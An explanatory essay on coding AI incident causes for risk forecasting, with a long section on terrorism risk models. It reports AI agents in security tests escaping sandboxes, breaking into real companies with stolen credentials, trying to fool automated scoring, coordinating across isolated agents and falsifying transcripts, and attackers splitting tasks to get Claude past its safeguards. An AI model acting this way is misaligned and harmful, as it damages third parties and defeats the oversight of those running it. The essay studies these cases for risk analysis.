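- forensic data such as logs of what the agent did
- dates, places and sources

The list has no separate field for intent. A root cause might be "the agent could issue refunds without checking the order history," which is true whether a customer found the gap by accident or a fraudster exploited it. Trout and colleagues call the list preliminary and leave the full reporting template to a later paper, so there is still time to add the missing fields, six of which would help most.

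- **Actor.** Record whether the person was an outsider, an insider, an ordinary user or unknown, and whether anyone has identified them.

- **Access.** Record what the person could already do before the incident, such as fill in a public form or log in as staff. The AI Incident Database includes a former California police officer who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. An estimate based on outsiders breaking in would miss someone like him.

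- **Evidence of intent.** Record what the judgment rests on, such as a confession, a conviction or the same odd wording from several accounts. "Nobody looked" should be a different entry from "we looked and found nothing."

- **Attempts seen.** Record how many tries the company detected, including failures, over what period and by what method.

- **Confidence.** Rate each answer separately, since the coder may be sure that an attack took place and unsure who was behind it.

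- **Date of recoding.** When someone changes the cause, record the date and the reason, and keep the old entry so that others can reconstruct earlier counts.

Some databases already record part of this information in notes. Editors of the AI Incident Database are supposed to take special care when attribution is contested, and to note any uncertainty that another editor could not reconstruct. These notes help the next editor, but an actuary can't easily add them up.

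More fields also mean more work, and reviewers of the plan warned Trout and colleagues that a reporting system detailed enough to be useful could overburden the people filling it in, especially at companies that only deploy AI. The refund company could complete all six fields for losses above $500 and only the first for smaller ones. But fraudsters could then keep each loss just below $500, so the company should also investigate a random sample of the small losses.

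### Three incidents, coded

The accident happened in an Arkansas program that provided home care to people with disabilities. An algorithm set each person's hours of care from a health questionnaire, and many people lost hours although their health had not changed. Hoffmann reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, producing wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the program. Neither the agency nor its vendor found the error, despite continuing complaints, until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

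In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large-scale cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code, as TIME reported. Anthropic attributed the attack with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded at a few. The attackers posed as security testers and split the work into harmless-looking pieces to get past Claude's safeguards. Claude was therefore both a tool used against the organizations and a target itself, because the attackers had to deceive it first.

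The uncertain case involves Google's image search, which returned pictures of portable ovens on wheels for "Jewish baby stroller." Hoffmann classifies this as misuse by antisemitic groups, who labeled the pictures with that phrase so that the search engine would match them to it. The AI Incident Database describes the results only as "allegedly" the product of a hate speech campaign. No such stroller exists, so there were no genuine pictures to compete with the offensive ones. A few vile jokes on obscure websites could have had the same effect without anyone trying to manipulate Google, and users would have seen what looked like a malfunction in either case.

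| Field | Arkansas care hours | Claude Code attack | Google image results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | State agency and its vendor | Outsiders | People online, not identified |
| Harm intended | No | Yes | Yes toward Jews; unclear whether they aimed at the search engine |
| Part played by the AI | Actor | Tool and target | Target, if there was a campaign |
| Access | Ran the system | Used the product | Could post labeled pictures |
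| Evidence of intent | None; inspection found software errors | Developer's investigation | The labels themselves |
| Attempts seen | Not applicable | About 30 organizations | Unknown |
| Confidence in the cause | High | High | Low |

The Google case should stay classified as uncertain until better evidence turns up. An estimator can then do the calculation twice, once counting the uncertain cases as attacks and once not, and see whether the difference matters.

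### Biases that coding cannot remove

Some incidents never reach a coder. Trout and colleagues point out that AI agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. The people whose care hours Arkansas cut knew that something had changed, but someone who receives too large a refund is unlikely to complain, especially if they got it by fraud. The record therefore probably misses more attacks than accidents, though the difference is hard to estimate.

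An attack that is eventually discovered may first be recorded as a malfunction, because the damage is visible before its cause is known. The company could correct for this if it kept the dates on which it reclassified incidents. If it has since reclassified as fraud 5% of the wrong payments it recorded as accidents two years ago, it should expect to reclassify roughly 5% of this year's accidents over the next two years, provided it investigates them as thoroughly. Insurers make similar allowances for losses that have occurred but have not yet been reported.

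Public databases have longer delays. Atherton (2025) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some incidents surface late or enter the database well after the first reports. The database dates the image-search incident to August 2017 but gave it number 1057. In August 2025 the database was assigning numbers from 1153 upward, so the entry was probably only a few months old then. Anyone who had counted the 2017 incidents a few years before that would have missed it.

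Publicity distorts the proportions of different causes in incident records, as well as the number of incidents recorded. Journalists favor striking stories, and editors sometimes look for a particular kind. In its summer 2026 roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) says that one group of incidents partly reflects a deliberate research effort, and warns readers not to treat its categories as measures of frequency.

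The same caution applies to trends. The MIT AI Risk Repository found that the proportion of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion due to systems that lacked capability or robustness fell. Both changes may be real, but they may also reflect a different mix of reports. Image, voice and video generators now account for around half of reported incidents, and a surge in deepfake stories would shrink the share of malfunctions even if the number of malfunctions grew. The repository describes its trends as indicative.

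Incident records also don't measure exposure, which here means how much AI is used. Trout and colleagues tried to construct an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose almost fourfold and the usage index about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They still found a fall in nearly every check that left out one or two of the data sources.

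The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its incident index. The index combines harms that happened, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits, so a company that gets better at catching abuse will appear to have more of it. The index also had to leave out a mass removal of shared ChatGPT links in 2024. That removal followed a policy change at OpenAI and would have made up more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year.

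Usage is a reasonable denominator for accidents, since twice as many ordinary requests should produce about twice as many ordinary mistakes. Attacks don't necessarily grow in proportion to usage. If honest use grows 25-fold while successful attacks grow fivefold, attacks per unit of use fall by 80%, even though there are five times as many victims.

The number of failed attempts is the hardest to recover. Suppose the refund company knows only that 10 frauds succeeded last year. If fraudsters tried 100 times, 10% of attempts succeeded and few people were attacking the agent. If they tried 10,000 times, the agent stopped 99.9% of attempts and was under constant attack. The losses are the same in both cases, but in the first the company should fix the agent before more fraudsters find it, and in the second it should find out why so many are already targeting it.

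## Classifying harm that an AI system pursued on its own

Suppose the shop tells its refund agent to close every case by the end of the day. One case depends on a delivery record in a courier company's system, which the agent has no permission to open. The agent finds a courier employee's password in an old email, logs in, reads the record and closes the case. Nobody asked it to do that, and no fraudster was involved. This incident doesn't belong with the 20 mistaken refunds or the 10 frauds.

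In 2026 several AI developers disclosed real incidents of this kind.

### What the companies disclosed

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and called the breach, which happened during a test of their hacking ability, an "unprecedented cyber incident." The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, had reduced safeguards. They got out of an isolated testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, looking for information that would help them with the test.

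According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the break-in took place on July 11–13, and the models' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The motive remains in dispute. OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. Some agents joined in even though they recognized the attack was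 outside their assigned task.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test). One model continued after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

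Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm running the test, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Meta that described the same event as an "autonomous attack."

Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's statement that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that it had done no damage, and that this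 was not a case of misalignment.

Irregular also ran Google's test, and told Sabin that the same security issues were behind the incidents at other developers. Anthropic's four incidents also came from tests built by one partner, so the eight incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google are poor evidence of eight separate causes. An estimator who treats them as independent will expect similar incidents next year, although Irregular says it has fixed the known problems.

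### The case for "accident"

These incidents are accidents by the definition used so far, because nobody tried to cause them. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Some of the industry's harshest critics also take this view. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI described its own control failure in a way that also advertised its models. She sees an ordinary firm that cut corners, and quotes the security expert Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." The later news of ignored warnings strengthens her case. But her conclusion that someone left the models a way out fits Anthropic, Meta and Google better than OpenAI, whose models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

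The law also gives some support to the accident label. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who act "knowingly" or "intentionally." In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), former Justice Department official Kiran Raj says that it would be a big stretch to say the companies intended the break-ins, and that an agent's own intent would be hard to attribute to them.

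In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that the statute's provision on reckless damage might apply to a developer that turns off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet, because the developer may have disregarded a known risk. But that provision still requires intentional access, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system broke in. In the closest precedent they cite, an appeals court in 1991 upheld the conviction of a man who had intentionally released a self-replicating program, although it then spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

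Someone estimating how often AI systems cause harm can classify an incident without waiting for a court to rule on intent. A prosecutor's failure to prove intent bears on whom to punish, but it is very weak evidence of how often the same thing will happen again.

"Accident" is a poor category for forecasting. Six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about 43 per million, which looks like an ordinary error rate. But when the UK AI Security Institute tested one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is almost 5,000 times the rate in the first review. The two figures cover different mixes of models and count slightly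 different things, but ordinary mistakes rarely become thousands of times more common because a system has internet access.

The choice of exposure matters just as much. In its first review, Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which lowers the rate to about 1 in 120 million. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from work in which a break-in was never likely, not because the models had become safer.

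### The case for "attack"

For Hugging Face, the incident was a break-in. An intruder used stolen credentials, and the company's security team had to find it, stop it and work out what it had taken.

Coding the incident as an attack also captures how it happened. The agents searched for a way in, as a fraudster searches for wording that fools the refund agent, so a clean record in everyday use would have been weak evidence that they couldn't succeed. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Because the agents shared what they learned, a formula that treats each run as independent would be useless here.

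A forecast of human attacks starts with who might want something from the target, and how badly. Hugging Face could not have learned from studying criminal gangs that AI agents taking a test would soon have a use for it. The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent in the way it might deter a fraudster. The number of attempts also depended on the developer's schedule, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on July 8. If the people classifying incidents count such cases as human attacks, a busy month of testing will look like a rise in crime.

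Public databases haven't settled how to classify such cases. The OECD's incident monitor has at least three entries that cover the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) uses both "malfunction" and "attack" in its explanation. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes the break-in to misconfiguration in its summary, and *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines it with an unrelated court order. Someone who counted entries would get three incidents with three different causes.

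### The case for a third class

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent need not be malicious, and may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authorized scope. Harm of this kind can be called "overreach". It occurs when an AI system takes access that no one entitled to grant it had granted, and that no one wanted it to take.

The reason for a separate class is that overreach has its own arithmetic:

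expected cases = runs × share of runs with a motive and an opening × chance that the agent takes the opening

Suppose the refund agent handles a million requests a year and can't finish 200 of them with the access it has. Each of those 200 has a way around the restriction, and the agent takes it 3% of the time. The company should expect six cases a year. If the courier changes its system and 20,000 requests get stuck, the company should expect 600, even though the customers, the fraudsters and the agent haven't changed. If the company sends stuck requests to a person instead, the number should fall to almost zero.

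Getting stuck on a task also mattered at OpenAI. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

Changes that raise or lower the rate of overreach often affect errors and human attacks differently:

| Change | Ordinary errors | Attacks by people | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many runs | About twice as many | Perhaps no change | About twice as many, if the share of stuck tasks stays the same |
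| More capable model | Usually fewer | Harder to trick, though attackers have better tools too | More ways out, but the model may be better at recognizing when to stop |
| Wider permissions | Each error can cost more | A more attractive target | Fewer reasons to go outside, but more damage within reach |
| Tighter containment | About as many, with less damage | Fewer routes in | Fewer openings |

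### From test rates to real use

Anthropic tests new models for overreach by giving them a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Its November 2026 results showed fewer escapes by Claude Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

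The reported drop from 39% to 3.1% is large and suggests that a newer model can be much less prone to overreach than an older one. But the company can't use the 3.1% directly in a forecast for a deployed agent. Every scenario in this kind of test gives the model an opportunity to overreach, so the result estimates only the last term in the formula. The company still has to find out how often its own agent gets stuck when it has such an opportunity.

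The last term also depends on the setup. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that puts something useful for a routine task just outside a weak sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. A 96% reduction would lower a rate of 30% to 1.2% without any change to the model.

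Developers often remove safeguards for hacking tests, which makes the results look worse than they would in real use. Anthropic and OpenAI both say the protections on their public products would have blocked or detected the behavior they disclosed. But the companies are judging their own products, and a customer who gives an agent unusually broad access may not get the same protection.

Models often suspect they are being tested, which could raise or lower a measured rate. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the model's behavior changes as a result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*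 (2026) reports that the UK institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognize tests.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never reaches outside when it suspects a test. If it was suspicious in 43% of scenarios, a measured rate of 3.1% implies a rate of 5.4% when it isn't suspicious. If it was suspicious in 90% of them, the implied rate is 31%. (The 43% comes from a different set of tests, so neither figure is an estimate for Mythos 5.2.)

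The opposite effect is at least as worrying. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models broke into real companies partly because they mistook the companies for part of an exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned that what it was about to do would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The same suspicion of being tested that makes a model behave well in tests could make it behave badly in real use.

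### A coding rule

Coders can ask three questions in order:

1. Did a person want the harm, or steer the AI toward it? If so, code an attack. If nobody can tell, code the cause as unknown.
2. If no person did, did the AI take access that nobody entitled to give it had given? If so, code overreach.
3. If it did not, code an accident.

This rule classifies the Hugging Face intrusion and the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents as overreach. The Replit agent's reported deletion of a live database remains an accident, since the agent apparently already had access to the data. A separate field should record whether the agent broke through a barrier or the developer had left access open. That keeps Klonick's point in the record, because one incident can involve both a security lapse by the developer and overreach by the agent.

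The rule puts Gemini's case of mistaken identity in the same class as OpenAI's agents, some of which recognized that they were out of bounds. Separating the two cases would mean relying on what the models wrote about their reasoning, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

A more serious weakness is that the first question usually depends on the developer's account of its own intentions. A company that wanted a rival's data could give an agent a demanding goal and broad access, say nothing about limits, and later call the result overreach. Outsiders may never hear of it. Reporting such incidents is often voluntary (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), and Google felt that its three incidents did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three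 other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its first review, and neither had noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

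## Estimating what an attacker will choose

A company can forecast overreach partly by counting how often its agent gets stuck. To forecast attacks by people, it has to estimate what those people will decide to do. Terrorism analysts have faced the same problem with far more at stake, and they have disagreed sharply over a formula that many of them use:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

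Threat is the probability that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. For the refund agent, these correspond to the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity. Last year there were 100 attempts, 10% of them succeeded, and each success lost $1,000 on average, for a total loss of $10,000.

The formula is popular because it splits a very hard question into three that different people can attempt. Intelligence officers can estimate who wants to attack, engineers can test the defenses, and doctors or accountants can estimate the damage. Officials can then multiply the answers to compare the risk to a port with the risk to a stadium. The formula is mathematically correct as long as each factor is conditional on the one before it.

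Analysts often estimate the factors separately. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, points out that the formula ignores correlations among them, which can reverse its rankings. Suppose the shop takes refund requests by chat and by email, and each successful fraud costs $100. On any day there is a 50% chance that somebody tries to cheat by chat and a 50% chance that a try works, so chat fraud costs an average of $25 a day. A human reviews email requests every other day. When the reviewer is in, no fraud would work and nobody tries. When the reviewer is out, there is an 80% chance that somebody tries and an 80% chance that it works. Averaged over all days, email's threat and vulnerability are both 40%, so the formula gives $16 a day. The actual average is $32, because fraudsters try only when the reviewer is out. The formula would lead the shop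 to protect chat first, even though it loses more money through email.

The formula would have given the right answer if the shop had measured email's vulnerability only on the days that fraudsters choose. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that simply multiplying the three factors does not work for terrorism, because an intelligent attacker looks for high vulnerability and high consequences together. It still described the factors as a sensible way to organize information.

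### The bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens and toxins by risk. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of a possible attack and has a probability on every branch. Engineers developed such trees to study failures in nuclear reactors and other systems, an approach called probabilistic risk assessment. Some branches in the DHS tree were matters of chance, but others were decisions by terrorists, such as which pathogen to use, and experts supplied probabilities for those too.

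DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter in the review committee's 2008 report, objects that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage each choice would do. The committee wanted those probabilities to be derived from a model of the terrorists' aims. It said nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS corrected this and other faults.

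In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) made the same case by imagining experts using the method before September 11, 2001. The experts would have multiplied a small probability that al-Qaeda would choose the World Trade Center by a small probability that it would choose planes, and the risk would have looked insignificant. The example is only partly convincing, because any particular plot is improbable in advance and an event tree is supposed to add up many of them. But the multiplication does go wrong if the experts treat the two choices as unrelated, since attackers pick a weapon that suits the target.

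DHS (2008) indignantly rebutted the draft report. It said that its intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and how they make decisions before giving any probabilities, and that a committee member had conceded that the analysts could have allowed for the adversary's intelligence in their numbers. A simpler analysis that DHS ran in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities, although two methods can agree and both be wrong about terrorists. DHS also noted that the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had developed one of the models the committee recommended. DHS was defending its own product, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

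The dispute then moved to the journals. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) answered the commentary, noting that governments and businesses had used the approach for more than 30 years in areas such as industrial safety and medicine. In 2010 Ezell and four colleagues defended the three-factor formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the estimator currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist's decision and a storm or a broken machine. Gerald Brown, who had sat on the committee, and Tony Cox set out to refute that claim.

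### Two attacks and one defense budget

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses a main example in which an attacker can carry out attack A or attack B, but not both. Everyone agrees that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, and the defenses reduce the deaths rather than the chance of success, so they don't affect his choice.

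If he can learn nothing more before he acts, he picks B. The defender should then protect B:

- defending B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives
- splitting the defense saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000

Now suppose the attacker can research B first and find out for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that the news is good, in which case he attacks B and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that the news is bad, in which case he turns to A and has a 30% chance of success. The order of the two defenses reverses:

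- defending B still saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000, and nobody if he turns to A
- splitting the defense saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender's figures of 30% and 60% are correct whether or not the attacker does research. An expert could supply accurate probabilities for each attack and still recommend the wrong defense, because the right defense depends on what the attacker will know. B's 40% chance of failure protects the public only if the attacker hasn't done research. An attacker who has done it will learn in advance if B would fail, and will choose another attack.

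Research won't change the attacker's choice if every possible finding favors the same target. If he could learn only that B's chance was 80% or 40%, and A's 35% or 25%, he would choose B in every case, so the defender should protect B.

The attacker might also be able to research both options fully. If he prefers A when both would work, he attacks A with a probability of 30% and B with a probability of 42%, and gives up the other 28% of the time. Every attack he launches succeeds, so without any defense the expected death toll is 720,000, compared with 600,000 when he does no research. Brown and Cox nevertheless call this the lowest-risk case, since it is the only one in which an attack isn't certain.

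A defender who doesn't know which research is possible can't settle on one probability for A. It could be 0%, 30% or 40%. Brown and Cox use the term uncertainty set for a collection of probabilities like this, all consistent with what the defender knows. They recommend working out the expected loss of each defense under every member of the set and choosing the defense whose worst result is smallest. Their numbers give these expected deaths:

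| Defense | No research | Research on B | Research on both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defense is the best choice by this rule. It leads to 60,000 more deaths than defending B if the attacker does no research, but 36,000 fewer if he researches B and 198,000 fewer if he researches both.

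### Success rates that point the wrong way

Counting past attacks doesn't remove the problem, as another of Brown and Cox's invented examples shows. The defender has records of 1,100 attacks of type A, of which 46% succeeded, and 1,011 of type B, of which 11% succeeded. Type A looks like the bigger weakness. But the attackers know something that the defender does not, which is who carried out each attack:

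| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, but its overall success rate is lower because the attackers have mostly sent their weakest people to attempt it. If the defender strengthens A and everyone moves to B, the share of all attacks that succeed rises from 29% to 49%, assuming each group's success rate on B stays the same.

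An attacker's choice of when to act also affects his chance of success. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until that chance reaches some level. Suppose the chance on any day is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If he acts as soon as it reaches 50%, he will succeed 75% of the time, after an average of two days. If he waits for 90%, he will succeed 95% of the time, after an average of ten days. The target is the same in both cases, so any estimate of its vulnerability needs an assumption about the attacker's patience.

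### Estimates that change what they estimate

An attacker who sees or guesses the defender's estimates can use them to choose an attack. Brown and Cox imagine experts ranking five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and chooses the third. The attacks the experts ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. Reordering the list would only make the attacker choose a different attack.

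An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who doesn't know what would work may try whatever the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. He then chooses the top attack because it was ranked first, so a list in random order would have predicted his choice just as well.

The two attackers may see the same estimates, and the defender can't tell from the estimates alone which kind of attacker is reading them. Keeping the defender's analysis secret helps with both problems, but not in the example of attacks A and B, where the attacker never sees it.

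### The case for using probabilities anyway

Ezell and Collins (2011) answered in a one-page *Letter to the Editor*. As quoted in Brown and Cox's *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), they argued that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both replies are right, though a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice.

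The letter also cited a military project that aimed to forecast international crises with 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project, which found that a naive model could come close to that target by mostly predicting that current conditions would continue. Such a model misses every new conflict and every conflict that ends.

Even so, there is a strong case for using probabilities. A defender has to allocate the budget somehow, and planning for the worst case can waste good evidence. Suppose intelligence suggests only a 10% chance that the attacker can research B. Defending B then leaves 72,000 expected deaths, while splitting the defense, as the worst-case rule recommends, leaves 122,400, about 50,000 more. The rule is also very sensitive to what the analyst includes in the uncertainty set. Adding one far-fetched but catastrophic attack may shift the whole budget to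 that attack.

DHS argued that the intelligence agencies have real but incomplete data on what terrorists decide and do. The National Research Council agreed only in part, observing that reports rarely identify the attacker, target, technique and timing together. Analysts can still use a vague report, such as a rumor that a group has lost interest in ports, when they estimate probabilities.

Models of the attacker's reasoning need evidence too, and some of it may be harder to get. DHS pointed out that the committee's models assumed terrorists would choose whatever did the most harm, but even the US government could not always predict which choices those were. A realistic model would need to represent how much harm terrorists expect to do, and DHS had no data on that. Terrorists may also have goals other than killing as many people as possible, such as gaining publicity or recruits.

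These are good arguments for estimating probabilities, and they still hold if the probabilities change when the defense changes. The National Research Council warned that ignoring attackers who switch targets will overstate a defense's value, while ignoring those who give up will understate it.

### Models in which the attacker responds

Several methods use probabilities only for chance events and calculate the attacker's choice. Parnell and colleagues proposed three, the simplest of which is a decision tree. It resembles the DHS event tree, except that at each of the terrorist's decisions the model picks the branch with the greatest expected damage.

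The second proposal has three stages. The defender makes investments that are too large to hide, such as buying 100 million doses of a vaccine. The attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack that remains. The defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. A computer searches for the investments that minimize the final damage. The third proposal uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. It varies the consequences at random over many runs and counts how often each choice is best, so that the analyst doesn't overlook an attack that is almost as attractive as the leading one.

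The National Academies committee acknowledged that the three-stage model is very conservative, because it assumes that the attacker wants to maximize exactly what the defender wants to minimize. If the attacker wants something else, the committee noted, the defender will do better than the model predicts. This partly answers DHS, because it limits how bad the result can be, but the defender may still have spent the money in the wrong place.

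Adversarial risk analysis is less pessimistic. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as a remedy for weaknesses on both sides, since game theory usually assumes that opponents know each other's aims and beliefs, while conventional risk analysis can't represent an opponent's strategic thinking. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe the method from the position of a defender who moves first:

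1. Write down the attacker's problem as he would see it, including what he could do, what he wants and what he knows.
2. Wherever the answer is uncertain, use a range of possibilities with a probability for each.
3. Simulate a large number of attackers drawn from those ranges, and let each choose his best attack against a given defense.
4. Use the share that choose each attack as its probability, and repeat for every defense.
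5. Pick the defense with the best expected result.

In Brown and Cox's example, the analyst would ask how likely it is that the attacker can research B. If 10% of the simulated attackers can, 4% of all simulated attackers attack A, and the defender should protect B. If 90% can, 36% attack A, and splitting the defense between A and B is better. The two defenses are equally good when 62.5% can research B, so a defender who is confident that the probability is well above or below 62.5% doesn't need to know it exactly.

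The analyst can also assume a mix of attackers, such as one-third who don't think about the defender and one-third who think one step ahead. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason more than two steps ahead, except in highly structured games such as chess. They also admit that every version of the method takes significant effort and still relies on judgment for its inputs. The method's advantage is that an analyst may be able to find evidence about an attacker's skills and sources of information when there is none about which target he will choose.

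Nobody has settled which approach predicts best. In 2010, the National Research Council called the subject controversial and said full game-theoretic methods were not ready for problems of realistic complexity, although it urged DHS to explore them. It also quoted a group of defense advisers who thought it impossible to validate predictions of rare events that have never happened, an objection that applies to every method in the dispute.

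### An attacker who can rehearse

Unlike DHS, a company with a refund agent can stage attacks on a copy of its agent as often as it likes. But a fraudster may be able to do nearly the same. If the agent uses a widely available model, the fraudster can rent that model or a similar one, give it the instructions a shop would probably write, and practice attacking it.

Suppose a fraudster has two schemes. A crafted message has a 60% chance of fooling the agent, and a doctored photo of a broken kettle has a 30% chance. The shop will ban him after one failure, and a success is worth $1,000. The shop can concentrate its checks on messages, which cuts the loss from a successful message to $100, or spread them across both schemes, which cuts the loss from a success with either to $200. Without rehearsal, he sends the message. The shop's expected loss per fraudster is then $60 if it concentrates its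 checks and $120 if it spreads them.

An attacker can research the real agent, though imperfectly, by rehearsing on a similar model. Suppose rehearsal correctly predicts 90% of the cases in which the real agent would pay and 90% of those in which it would refuse. The message fails in rehearsal 42% of the time. When it does, it has only a 14% chance of working on the real agent, so the attacker switches to the photo. Concentrating the checks on messages now leaves an expected loss of $180, while spreading them leaves $133.

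If rehearsal were right only 70% of the time, a message that failed in practice would still have a 39% chance of working against the real agent. That is a better chance than the photo has, so the attacker would send the message anyway, and the shop should concentrate on defending against messages. With these numbers, that remains the better defense as long as rehearsal is right less than about 78% of the time.

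The shop can estimate that percentage by sending the same crafted messages to its own agent and to several public models and checking how often the results match. It shouldn't assume that a different company's model will behave differently, since most of the models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed on the same variant of one question.

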